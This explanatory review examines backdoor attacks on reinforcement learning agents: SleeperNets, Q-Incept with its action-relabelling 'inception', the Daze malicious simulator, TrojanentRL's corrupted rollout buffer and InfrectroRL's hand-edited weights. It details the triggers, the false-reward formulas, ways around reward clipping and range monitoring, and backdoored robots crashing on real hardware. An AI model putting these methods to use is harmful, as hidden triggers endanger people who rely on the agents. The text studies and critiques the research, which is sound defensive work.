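Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six tasks: the Atari games Breakout and Q*bert, Car Racing (a video game), Highway Merge, Safety Car (a simulated robot car that steers by lidar) and Trade BTC (bitcoin trading). In the four tasks with image observations, the trigger was a 6-by-6 checkerboard at the top of the frame. All agents learned with PPO and chose from a short list of actions, even in tasks such as Car Racing where the original controls are continuous. The researchers trained three agents per setting, each with a different random seed.

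They compared SleeperNets with two earlier attacks, both in weakened form. TrojDRL-W is TrojDRL's weak targeted attack. BadRL-M is a variant of the attack in *BadRL* (Cui et al., 2024), which poisons only the states where the target action would do the most harm. The original attack can also optimise the trigger pattern, but BadRL-M uses the same hand-made trigger as the other attacks.

| Task | Success: SleeperNets | Success: TrojDRL-W | Success: BadRL-M | Return: SleeperNets | Return: TrojDRL-W | Return: BadRL-M |
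|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100 | 57.2 ± 29.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 99.0 | 91.4 | 100 |
| Safety Car | 100 | 86.7 ± 3.3 | 70.6 ± 17.4 | 96.5 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Trade BTC | 100 | 97.5 ± 0.5 | 38.8 ± 41.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Car Racing | 100 | 73.0 ± 46.7 | 44.1 ± 47.0 | 97.0 | 26.6 | 98.1 |
| Breakout | 100 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.3 ± 0.6 | 100 | 97.7 | 84.4 |
| Q*bert | 100 | 98.4 ± 0.5 | 47.2 ± 22.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

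*Attack success rate, with standard deviation over three runs, and benign return as a share of an unpoisoned agent's. All figures are percentages. The standard deviation of SleeperNets' success rate was 0 on every task.*

SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate on all six tasks and kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. BadRL-M did worst on Highway Merge because the task has few highly damaging moments, so the attack rarely inserted the trigger.

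Several of the averages combine very different runs. On Car Racing, agents attacked with TrojDRL-W obeyed the trigger 73.0% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46.7 points. Two runs near 100% and one near 19% would produce these figures, so the average doesn't describe a typical agent.

The success rates are more reliable than the returns. Rathbun and colleagues capped the return ratios at 100%, so the table doesn't show whether a backdoored agent scored above a normal one, and some attacks tied at 100% may actually differ. The returns also varied widely. On Safety Car, SleeperNets' return of 96.5% had a standard deviation of 25.4 points, so its lead over TrojDRL-W's 81.3% is uncertain.

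SleeperNets also benefited from being tested with more settings. The researchers reported the best result for each attack, but on most tasks they tried six settings for SleeperNets and two for each of its rivals. On Safety Car, all six settings reached 100% success, but the benign return ranged from 73.6% to 96.5%. An attacker who picked one setting without trying the others could have damaged the agent noticeably more than the reported result suggests.

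### How much of the gain comes from the dynamic reward?

The practical version of SleeperNets multiplies the subtracted future value by a weight, $\alpha$. The attacker subtracts all of that value at $\alpha = 1$ and none of it at $\alpha = 0$, which leaves a fixed reward of $\pm c$ in the poisoned state. Comparing the two settings shows how much the subtraction contributes.

On Car Racing with $c = 10$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 to 1 increased SleeperNets' success rate from 22.3% to 73.7% to 100%, while the benign return stayed above 94%. TrojDRL-W showed the trade-off between attack success and normal return expected from the toy tasks. With $c = 5$, the agent kept 96.2% of its normal return, but the attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With $c = 10$, the success rate rose to 73.0%, but the agent's return fell to 26.6%.

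Highway Merge is harder to read. The runs that reached 100% there seem to be ones with the subtraction switched off. With the trigger in at most 0.5% of steps and $\alpha = 0$, SleeperNets still beat TrojDRL-W easily at every size of reward:

| $c$ | SleeperNets ($\alpha = 0$) | TrojDRL-W |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 11.4% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 30.6% |
| 40 | 100% | 57.2% |
| 50 | 100% | 56.7% |

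*Attack success rate on Highway Merge.*

Rathbun and colleagues attribute this to the outer-loop approach. They describe the reward changes as equal in size across the attacks at $\alpha = 0$, but the attacker in their published algorithm still adjusts the reward before each poisoned state, and TrojDRL's doesn't. That adjustment could account for some of the gap.

The timing of the trigger may explain more. Under TrojDRL-W, an agent that obeys the trigger merges to the right at a random moment and may well crash. Under SleeperNets, the agent chose the recorded merges to the right without seeing a trigger, so fewer of them should end in a crash as it learns to drive. The target action then appears to lose less reward in the training data than it really does, and a fixed reward can be enough. Rathbun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why the same fixed rewards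 failed on Car Racing.

SleeperNets also needed less poisoning than TrojDRL-W. On Highway Merge, with $c = 40$ and the subtraction again switched off, it succeeded 95.1% of the time with a poisoning budget of 0.25%. TrojDRL-W needed a budget of 2.5% to reach 92.1%, and its agent lost about 11% of its normal return. But SleeperNets succeeded only 1.1% of the time at a budget of 0.1%, and at 5% its agent kept only 77.4% of the normal return.

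SleeperNets often reached 100% success early in training. The researchers then paused the poisoning, which lowered the actual poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on Trade BTC. A real attacker would have to keep testing the agent with the trigger during training to do the same.

Dynamic poisoning also gives the attacker no control over the size of the false rewards, which grow with the future reward they have to cancel. The swerving car's natural rewards were between −1 and 1, but the attacker had to insert a reward of −99. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledged that a victim who scans for outliers might notice such values. In later work on inception attacks, they showed that SleeperNets can fail outright if the training software clips rewards to their normal range.

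## Does the attack survive when rewards must stay in their normal range?

A false reward of −99 is easy to spot in a task whose rewards run from −1 to 1. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) raised this objection to TrojDRL and SleeperNets in *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and showed that both attacks often fail when false rewards must stay within the task's normal range. They then built Q-Incept, an attack that keeps false rewards within that range and compensates by also changing the recorded actions. They published a revised version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

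### Clipping and monitoring

Some training code already limits rewards for reasons unrelated to security. In their 2013 Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that they could use one learning rate for games with very different scores. They accepted that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Stable-Baselines3, a library of training code, still clips Atari rewards this way by default, according to its *Atari Wrappers* documentation page.

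Reward clipping stops an attacker only if it happens after the tampering. If a malicious simulator sends a reward of −99, clipping changes it to −1 before the agent learns from it. An attacker who edits the stored record does so after clipping, so the agent learns from the full −99.

A victim can also monitor the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues propose that the victim work out the lowest and highest rewards the task can give, $L$ and $U$, and stop training to investigate if any reward falls outside them. On Highway Merge, both TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards far outside this range. The check raises no false alarms if $L$ and $U$ are correct. These limits are easier to determine for a video game than for bitcoin trading, where nobody knows the largest possible daily profit.

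To pass the check, the attacker must keep every false reward between $L$ and $U$, estimating these limits from the rewards seen so far. *TooBadRL* (2025) describes an attack built around optimising the trigger, in which the attacker can similarly set the false reward to the highest reward seen in an initial period without poisoning. Even TrojDRL's modest rewards can fall outside the limits. In Q*bert, for example, the clipped rewards are always 0 or 1, so a penalty of −1 is out of range.

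### A task that bounded rewards can't corrupt

A small example shows what the attacker loses. The agent begins in a state called Start, where it has two actions. The target action ends the episode with no reward. The other leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent earns 1 at every step forever. That action is therefore worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

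Now the attacker places the trigger in Start and changes the reward there:

| False reward in Start | Value of target action | Value of other action, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value of other action, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $+c$ or $-c$ | $c$ | $9 - c$ | $99 - c$ |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept between 0 and 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

A fixed bonus works only if $c$ is above 4.5 at the lower discount factor, or above 49.5 at the higher one. SleeperNets works at both, but only by giving the other action a false reward of −9 or −99. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can at most give a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the other. The target action's return is then 1, compared with 9 or 99 for the other action, and it is the lower of the two at any $\gamma$ above 1/2.

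Forcing the target action during training, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does, doesn't change these numbers. The forced action still earns 1 and ends the episode, and the other action is still worth 9 or 99. Rathbun and colleagues note that this holds for both PPO and DQN, because in this example the values of the next states don't depend on the agent's policy.

An earlier paper by Rangi, Xu and colleagues, *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), supports the same conclusion. It studied attackers who want to replace the agent's whole policy, without a trigger, and who tamper only when the agent departs from the desired policy. With rewards limited to the range 0 to 1, the paper proved that changing only rewards fails on some tasks, as does changing only actions. Changing both works against any learning algorithm that meets a standard of efficiency.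 Whenever the agent picks a wrong action, the attacker carries out the desired action instead and sets the reward to 0, so the wrong action leads to the same next state as the desired one but gives less reward.

### Adversarial inception

Rathbun and colleagues make the opposite swap, which they call adversarial inception. When the agent takes the target action in response to the trigger, the attacker makes the task continue as if the agent had taken the best available action. In the example, the agent takes the target action in Start but moves on to Prosper instead of ending the episode. The target action is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, against 9 for the other action. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the values are 100 and 99. The target action is worth 1 more at any discount factor, and every reward stays in the normal range.

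Rathbun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a self-driving car whose target action is to turn right. During training, when the trigger appears and the agent chooses to turn right, the attacker makes the car go straight instead, so turning right seems safe. After deployment, the attacker no longer swaps the action, and the same choice takes the car off the road.

The attacker also adjusts the reward in the poisoned state. Let $r$ be the natural reward there and $\hat{r}$ the reward on the step before. The false reward is

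$$R' = \begin{cases} \min\left[\,r + \dfrac{\hat{r} - L}{\gamma},\; U\,\right] & \text{for the target action} \\[2ex] \max\left[\,r - \dfrac{U - \hat{r}}{\gamma},\; L\,\right] & \text{for any other action} \end{cases}$$

The bonus depends on the previous reward because the attacker has to change that reward too. As in SleeperNets, this correction keeps the trigger from distorting the value of the action that led to it. The corrected reward must also stay in range, which limits the bonus. Suppose the range is 0 to 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, the previous reward was 0.45 and the current one is 0.2. The largest possible bonus is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, which raises the current reward to 0.7. The correction lowers the previous reward by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, to exactly 0.

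### What the theorems say

The first theorem is that the target action has the highest value in every poisoned state of the corrupted task, whatever policy the agent follows. The second is the same guarantee that SleeperNets has for clean states, which is that a policy is optimal in the clean states of the corrupted task if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

The second theorem is more surprising, since the attacker now changes what happens after an action. It holds because the swap never gives the agent a better outcome than its best available action would, so the best achievable return is the same in both tasks. A poor policy scores higher than it should, because the swap improves the outcome each time the policy obeys a trigger. But its mistakes in clean states still lower its return, so it can't outperform the optimal policy.

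The proofs use the same assumptions about poisoned states as the SleeperNets proofs. The proof of the first theorem also misses a case, because it drops the limits $U$ and $L$ from the formula to simplify the algebra. If the previous reward and the current one are both at the bottom of the range, there is no room for a bonus or a penalty, and the target action only ties with the best action. An agent could then ignore the trigger without losing any reward. This case would be common in a game where most steps earn nothing.

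### How Q-Incept puts this into practice

A real attacker doesn't know the best action in each state. Q-Incept is also an outer-loop attack, so the attacker can't change what the agent did. Instead, the attacker looks for steps that turned out well and relabels them.

To find these steps, the attacker trains a second network on the victim's clean experience, using DQN. This network estimates the Q-function, and the attacker scores each recorded action by how far its estimated value lies above or below an average for the agent's current policy. The attacker mostly poisons steps with very high or very low scores:

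- **After a good action**, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The record now shows the target action leading to a good outcome.
- **After a bad action**, the attacker adds the trigger but leaves the action as it was. The record now shows disobedience leading to a bad outcome.

Q-Incept sets rewards with a cruder rule than the formula above. It gives the target action the highest reward seen so far and any other action the lowest, then corrects the previous reward as far as the range allows. Rathbun and colleagues found that this raised the success rate with little effect on the agent's return. The rule also breaks the ties described above, though the theorems no longer strictly apply.

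On most tasks, the attacker ended up changing the action in about half of the poisoned steps. The agent therefore saw examples of both taking the target action and not taking it, a mix that TrojDRL's strong attacker had to force.

### The experiments

Rathbun and colleagues tested the three attacks on seven tasks, using agents trained with PPO and five training seeds per setting. Every attack had to keep its false rewards within the range of the natural rewards seen so far. The tasks included Frogger, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, and CAGE-2, a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network against an intruder.

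| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100 | 55.6 ± 39.3 | 22.5 ± 20.7 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100 | 0.0 | 4.4 ± 9.9 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100 | 11.3 ± 6.9 | 13.5 ± 4.5 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 99.3 ± 0.4 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100 | 87.0 ± 29.1 | 54.0 ± 2.9 |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2 ± 15.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 5.6 ± 7.7 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6 ± 23.3 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 1.2 ± 0.7 |

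*Attack success rate with bounded rewards, in per cent, with standard deviation over five runs where it is not zero.*

The limit on rewards explains most of the older attacks' failures. In their 2026 paper on untrusted simulators, Rathbun and colleagues ran the same two attacks at the same 0.3% rate without the limit. SleeperNets reached 100% on Q*bert, Frogger and Pacman, and TrojDRL reached 88.2%, 95.7% and 98.6%.

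Q-Incept did little harm to normal play. On the four Atari games, the agents in the table earned between 93% and 106% of the returns that the 2026 paper reports for unpoisoned agents. On Q*bert, Q-Incept's false rewards looked just like the natural ones, which matters because several earlier defences depend on abnormal rewards, as Yu and colleagues point out.

More poisoning sometimes made the older attacks less successful. On Frogger, TrojDRL succeeded 44.0% of the time at a 0.1% poisoning rate but only 4.4% at 0.3%. The two-action example suggests a reason. If obeying the trigger lowers the agent's total reward, extra poisoned steps help the agent learn this. Q-Incept improved with more poisoning on these tasks, but its lead at low rates was not always clear. At 0.1% on Pacman, it averaged 60.1% and TrojDRL 48.9%, with standard deviations of 46.1 and 30.3 points.

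### Was it a fair comparison?

Rathbun and colleagues set SleeperNets to subtract all of the agent's future reward, so that it would use the whole permitted range. This probably weakened the attack, and subtracting less might have worked better. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects 5 points of discounted future reward whatever it does. SleeperNets would set the false reward to −4 for obeying the trigger and −5 for disobeying. Clipping turns both into 0, so the agent gains nothing by obeying.

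With TrojDRL's $c$ set to 100, clipping gives the target action the highest permitted reward and every other action the lowest. Its poor results on five of the seven tasks are therefore better evidence that bounded rewards are not enough for the attack to succeed, even when the attacker also forces the agent's actions.

In the most direct test, Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without inception. They kept the same method of choosing steps and the same false rewards but left the recorded actions unchanged. The success rate stayed below 5%, compared with 93.2% for the full attack, so nearly all of the success on this task came from inception. They ran this test on only one task. Removing inception would probably have made little difference on Breakout, since TrojDRL succeeded there without it.

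### The two hard cases

Highway Merge was the hardest task for Q-Incept, even when the trigger appeared in one step out of ten. Rathbun and colleagues suggest three reasons. All of the task's rewards are positive, so the attacker can't impose a real penalty for disobedience. A crash ends the episode, so an agent that merges at the wrong moment loses a lot of future reward. The agents also learn the task quickly, so the attacker's own network has little time to learn which actions are good. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with at least 10 million for the Atari games.

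To test the last of these explanations, they gave the attacker a Q-function that was already fully trained. The average success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the attacker's poor Q-value estimates, which an attacker who could train on the task in advance would avoid.

It is less clear why the attack is harder in CAGE-2. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that the large number of actions contributes, as does the target action, doing nothing, which is always a poor choice when defending a network. A larger poisoning budget overcame this difficulty. Q-Incept's success rate rose from about 30% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 93.2% at 1% and 100% at 1.5%, while neither of the older attacks exceeded 6% even at 2%. In Q*bert, Q-Incept needed far less poisoning, succeeding 98.3% of the time at a rate of 0.03%, though only 21.1% at 0.01%.

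### What Q-Incept requires

Q-Incept works only when the agent chooses from a list of actions. Its theory requires the attacker to pick the action with the highest estimated value, which is simple with a list of six actions but not with a continuous steering angle. Rathbun and colleagues left Q-Incept out of the continuous-control tests in their 2026 paper for this reason, and said that extending it to continuous actions would need separate research.

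The attack also requires write access to the training data. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that help run mobile networks, describes Q-Incept as injecting synthetic transitions directly into the replay buffer. Attacking DQN requires even more access to the training process. A DQN agent reuses old transitions for a long time, and a relabelled action that once looked good may look poor after the agent has improved. Rathbun and colleagues therefore altered the transitions each time the agent drew them from the buffer. On Q*bert, this gave a success rate of 92.6% at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 88.5% at 1%.

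The Q-Incept paper assumes an attacker who can run programs on the training machine and change values in its memory. To support this, it cites a Verizon report that counted at least 5,175 system intrusions in 2024. That figure shows that break-ins are common, but not that intruders often change a training run's memory. Q-Incept's second network also slows training. On the researchers' desktop machine, Q*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets.

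Rathbun and colleagues warn that the failure of earlier attacks under reward limits may give developers "a false sense of security". Checking rewards alone is not enough to stop Q-Incept, which, with an adapted trigger, also got past state sanitisation, a defence that filters the agent's observations. But the attack leaves other evidence in the record, where the car turns right in one entry and is further down the same straight road in the next. A victim who kept a separate log of the agent's choices could compare it with the record.

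## Can a backdoor be planted without altering rewards or the training run?

A backdoor can be planted without altering rewards, or without altering the training run. In their 2026 paper on untrusted simulators, Rathbun and colleagues planted backdoors by tampering with a simulator that had no access to the agent's rewards, an attack they call Daze. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), Vyas, Caron and colleagues edited the agent's weights after training, an attack they call InfrectroRL. They also describe TrojanentRL, in which the attacker corrupts a piece of training software that victims then install themselves. TrojanentRL does alter rewards, but the attacker never has to break into the victim's computer.

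### A simulator that takes away control

Engineers often train robots in simulators because it is cheaper and safer than training on real hardware. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two widely used physics simulators, receive an action and return the next state, and the victim's own code computes the reward. A dishonest simulator developer therefore can't use TrojDRL, SleeperNets or Q-Incept, which all write false rewards. The developer also doesn't know what task the victim will choose, or which of the agent's actions turned out well.

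But the developer does control what happens after each action, and acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task. Daze turns this into a punishment. The simulator adds the trigger to a small share of observations, and what happens next depends on the agent's choice:

- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
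- If the agent does anything else, the simulator discards the choice and carries out random actions for several steps. Rathbun and colleagues call the agent "dazed" during this time, and its observations carry a second marker, such as added noise.

Suppose braking at a junction is worth 8 to a well-trained car, accelerating is worth 2, and the target action is to accelerate. If the car accelerates when it sees the trigger, the simulator shows it the same junction again without the trigger. The car then brakes and gets 8. If it brakes when it sees the trigger, the simulator replaces that action with braking or accelerating at random, which is worth 5 on average, and less if more random steps follow. The car therefore learns to accelerate at the trigger. On a real road, nothing intercepts the action, so the car drives into the junction when it sees the trigger.

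Q-Incept also makes the target action look harmless during training, but it adds false rewards. Under Daze, every reward correctly reflects what happened in the simulation, so a victim who checks that rewards stay in their normal range will find nothing wrong.

The marker on dazed states keeps the punishment separate from ordinary driving. Without it, the agent would encounter normal-looking states in which its actions had no effect, and learning from those could worsen its behaviour when no trigger is present.

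### The assumption and the two theorems

Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, it does better than picking one action at random and then carrying on as before:

$$V^\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\left[Q^\pi(s,a')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(A)$ means that every action is equally likely. They assume that for any unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one that does better. As written, this assumption requires the better policy to have a higher value in every state, which few tasks would satisfy. For instance, a mistake on the first level of a game doesn't lower the value of a state on the second. The proofs need only the weaker condition that random action is never optimal, meaning that there is no state in which all actions are equally good.

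Even this weaker condition fails in some ordinary tasks. In Breakout, the paddle's movements often make no difference while the ball is far away. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work, because a dazed agent is likely to reach a state where random actions reduce its return.

Under the assumption, they prove two theorems about the corrupted task:

1. An optimal policy always takes the target action in triggered states.
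2. An optimal policy is also optimal in the clean states of the original task.

Both follow from the same argument. An agent that always obeys the trigger is never dazed, so it can earn as much in the corrupted task as the best policy earns in the original. An agent that sometimes disobeys does no better than one that sometimes acts at random in the original task, which by assumption earns less than the best policy. Every optimal policy in the corrupted task must therefore always obey the trigger. Since such a policy is never dazed, its behaviour in clean states must also be optimal for the original task.

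For continuous actions, the first theorem guarantees only that the agent's action falls within a chosen distance of the target. The practical attack also differs slightly from the one in the proofs, because an agent that takes the target action uses a step to return to the state it was already in. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this delay lowers the value of later rewards by 1%, which should rarely matter. Like the SleeperNets theorems, these theorems describe the best policy for the corrupted task, which a neural network may not find.

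### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three MuJoCo tasks with continuous actions: Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (a single hopping leg) and Reacher (a jointed arm). The target action set every control to −1, which made the robots fall over or stop moving. The trigger was an artificial flag added to the state. They counted an attack as successful when every control was within 0.2 of its target. They also built two image-based robot tasks, Intersection and Waiter, in PyBullet.

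No earlier attack in the comparison was designed for continuous actions, so TrojDRL and SleeperNets were adapted by scaling the false reward with the distance from the target action.

| Task | Success: Daze | Success: TrojDRL | Success: SleeperNets | Return: Daze | Return: TrojDRL | Return: SleeperNets | Return: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 604 | 1,511 | 1,736 |
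| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 985 | 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −15.8 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 224 | 159 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 375 | 404 | 441 |

*Attack success rate and benign return in simulation, averaged over five PPO agents, at a 1% poisoning rate.*

Daze was the only attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time on all five tasks. Agents poisoned with Daze earned slightly less reward than unpoisoned ones on Half Cheetah and Waiter, but the differences were close to the normal variation between runs.

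Daze's advantage probably comes partly from how it guides the agent towards the target action. The further the agent's action is from the target, the more random steps follow. An action that is off by 1 leads to eight random steps, and one that is off by 0.25 leads to two. The agent can therefore improve gradually instead of having to find the target by chance. When the researchers cut the number of random steps to an eighth, the success rate on Hopper fell to between 25% and 40%.

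The results are weaker evidence that reward poisoning can't work with continuous actions, because Rathbun and colleagues wrote both adaptations themselves and suggest that better ones may be needed. They also didn't test UNIDOOR, which Ma and colleagues had already applied to such tasks. Daze's poisoning rate leaves out the dazed steps, which made up another 2% of training on Half Cheetah, so the simulator interfered with about 3% of steps in total. Rathbun and colleagues say that the other attacks did no better at higher poisoning rates.

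Daze did better against TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns a Q-function from a replay buffer. The attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all three MuJoCo tasks. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 learns directly that dazed states have a low value, whereas PPO infers this from noisier returns. The paper lists the same return for an unpoisoned Hopper agent under both algorithms, 2,085.4 with a standard deviation of 287.0. This looks like a copying error, so it is unclear whether the attack lowered TD3's return on Hopper.

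In four Atari games, at a 0.3% poisoning rate, Daze succeeded almost as often as the attacks that write false rewards. Its success rate was 99.3% on Q*bert, 99.9% on Frogger, 99.4% on Pacman and 97.6% on Breakout, compared with 100% on each game for SleeperNets. SleeperNets could write false rewards of any size in these tests. When the rewards had to stay within their normal range, it did far worse on Q*bert, Frogger and Pacman.

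Rathbun and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that Daze "greatly out-performs" earlier attacks on benign return. On Frogger, Daze led SleeperNets by three points, with standard deviations of around 100, and on Breakout it scored below both SleeperNets and TrojDRL.

Breakout was the hardest of the four games for Daze, though it had been the easiest for reward poisoning. The gap was larger with DQN agents, at 74.1% on Breakout and 96.5% on Q*bert. Breakout may be easy for reward poisoning and hard for Daze for the same reason, which is that a wrong move often does no harm. A few random moves are therefore a mild punishment for disobeying the trigger.

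### What happened on real robots

The researchers then moved the Intersection and Waiter agents onto physical robots. In Intersection, a small wheeled Turtlebot had to wait for another robot to clear a crossing before driving over it. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carried a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both robots saw through a depth camera, and the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling.

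The Turtlebot accelerated and hit the other robot when the foam was in view. In one video, it begins to stop, then drives on once the foam comes into view. The Fetch robot spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues, who presented Daze at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, call this the first example of a reinforcement learning backdoor transferring to robotic hardware.

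The evidence from the physical robots is these videos and the velocities recorded during two runs of each task. Rathbun and colleagues list Intersection and Waiter as real-world environments, but the success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from simulation, and they report no success rate or average return for the hardware. In Waiter, the robot drove forward both with and without the trigger, so only its turning shows the effect of the backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues also don't report how a cleanly trained robot responded to the foam, so they don't rule out that an unfamiliar object was enough to confuse the robot.

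The backdoor still worked with real camera noise and real motors, at least in rooms that closely matched the simulated ones. How reliably it would work elsewhere is unknown.

These tests also differ from the threat they represent because the researchers knew the victim's task and picked target actions that would cause failure. A developer who releases a general-purpose simulator doesn't know the task. Daze could still make an agent obey the trigger, but the developer would have to guess which action will do damage. Full acceleration, for example, is dangerous at a crossing but may be harmless on an empty road.

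### A component that infects every agent

In TrojanentRL, the attacker corrupts the code for the rollout buffer, which stores the agent's recent transitions. Most developers download this code and seldom read it. The corrupted buffer adds a white trigger to the corner of occasional images and changes the rewards to favour the target action. It handles all other transitions normally.

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their attack resembles TrojDRL's weak attack. They used the same actor-critic algorithm and nearly the same poisoning rate, between 0.020% and 0.025%. Unlike TrojDRL's, their attack repeats whenever the victim trains an agent with the infected software.

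Most backdoors don't survive retraining from scratch, because they are stored in the network's weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test of this on image classifiers. The attacker planted backdoors in three ways, and the defender reset the weights and trained the networks on a new set of faces. The two backdoors stored in the weights disappeared. The third was built into the network's structure and survived, so the trigger made the retrained network label every face as Will Smith.

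A victim could remove a backdoor of that kind by switching to a different network design, but this wouldn't remove TrojanentRL, because the buffer would corrupt the new network too. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats every defence based on retraining, as long as the defender keeps using the infected code. They report no retraining experiment, but the conclusion follows from how the attack works. So does the fact that retraining with a clean buffer would remove the backdoor.

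### Editing a finished agent

InfrectroRL requires no training. The attacker changes some of a trained agent's weights and uploads the altered agent to a public repository under a name close to the original. The idea comes from work on classifiers. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited weights directly and reached success rates above 96% on four datasets. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* describes a method that needs neither data nor retraining.

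Vyas and colleagues turn one neuron in each layer into part of a hidden switch. The neuron in the first layer responds only to the pixels where the trigger will go, because the attacker sets its other input weights to zero. The attacker then makes each trigger pixel as bright or as dark as possible, whichever excites the neuron more, and adjusts the neuron so that its output is

$$q(s) = \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \sum_{n} \left|w_n (s_n - \Delta_n)\right|\right)$$

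The sum runs over the trigger pixels, where $s_n$ is the pixel's actual value, $\Delta_n$ is its value in the trigger, $w_n$ is the neuron's weight for it, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. If the image contains the exact trigger, the sum is 0 and the neuron outputs $\lambda$. Any sizeable difference makes the sum larger than $\lambda$, and the neuron outputs 0. For example, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a weight of 2, the neuron outputs 0 if a single pixel is 0.9 where the trigger has 1.

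The chosen neurons in the later layers amplify this signal until the target action scores higher than all the others. Planting the backdoor this way takes minutes on a graphics processor, compared with hours or days for an attack during training.

The switch's precision protects normal behaviour but could be a problem outside video games. An attacker can insert exact pixel values into a digital image, whereas a camera would record a physical trigger slightly differently each time. Vyas and colleagues tested the attack only on Atari games.

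### The guarantee for untriggered behaviour

The attacker has taken over neurons that used to do something else, so the agent may play worse even when the trigger is absent. Vyas and colleagues try to limit this loss in two steps. They first show that, on clean inputs, the backdoored agent has the same expected return as a copy of the original agent with the switch neurons pruned, because the switch outputs 0 unless the trigger is present.

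They then bound the difference between the original policy $\pi$ and the pruned policy $\pi_p$:

$$\left|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)\right| \le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

$J$ is the expected return and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. $\delta$ limits the difference in next-state probabilities between the two policies, $B$ measures how strongly the network relied on the pruned part, and $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the agent's actions. The possible loss shrinks as $B$ gets smaller.

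The bound is too loose to guarantee much. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and no reward is negative, the returns of any two policies can differ by at most $100\,r_{\max}$. The bound's first term alone exceeds this limit when $\delta$ is above about 0.5%. Vyas and colleagues give no values of $\delta$ or $B$ for their agents.

The theorem also covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed actions. The researchers say that adding more layers would be easy, but that adding convolutional layers, which most Atari agents use, would not. The two steps also do not match, because the first step removes neurons while the proof of the bound removes one input to the network.

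### Results in six Atari games

The measured scores are more informative. Vyas and colleagues ran 150 episodes for each attack:

| Game | Success: TrojDRL | Success: TrojanentRL | Success: InfrectroRL | Benign return: TrojanentRL | Benign return: InfrectroRL | Return lost to trigger: TrojanentRL | Return lost to trigger: InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
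| Breakout | 26.9 | 29.9 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 100 | 40.8 | 98.7 |
| Q*bert | 32.9 | 31.3 | 100 | 89.5 | 85.2 | 70.9 | 100 |
| Space Invaders | 26.8 | 23.5 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 77.9 | 73.4 |
| Seaquest | 99.5 | 96.7 | 100 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 98.7 | 97.6 |
| Beam Rider | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.3 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 75.6 |

*All figures are percentages. Benign return is relative to an agent without a backdoor.*

InfrectroRL made the agents take the target action at least 99% of the time in every game. It doesn't depend on the agent discovering a reward, so it also worked in games that are hard to poison during training. It harmed normal play in three games, most of all in Q*bert, where the agent's return without the trigger fell by about 15%. A victim who knew the original agent's score might notice the drop.

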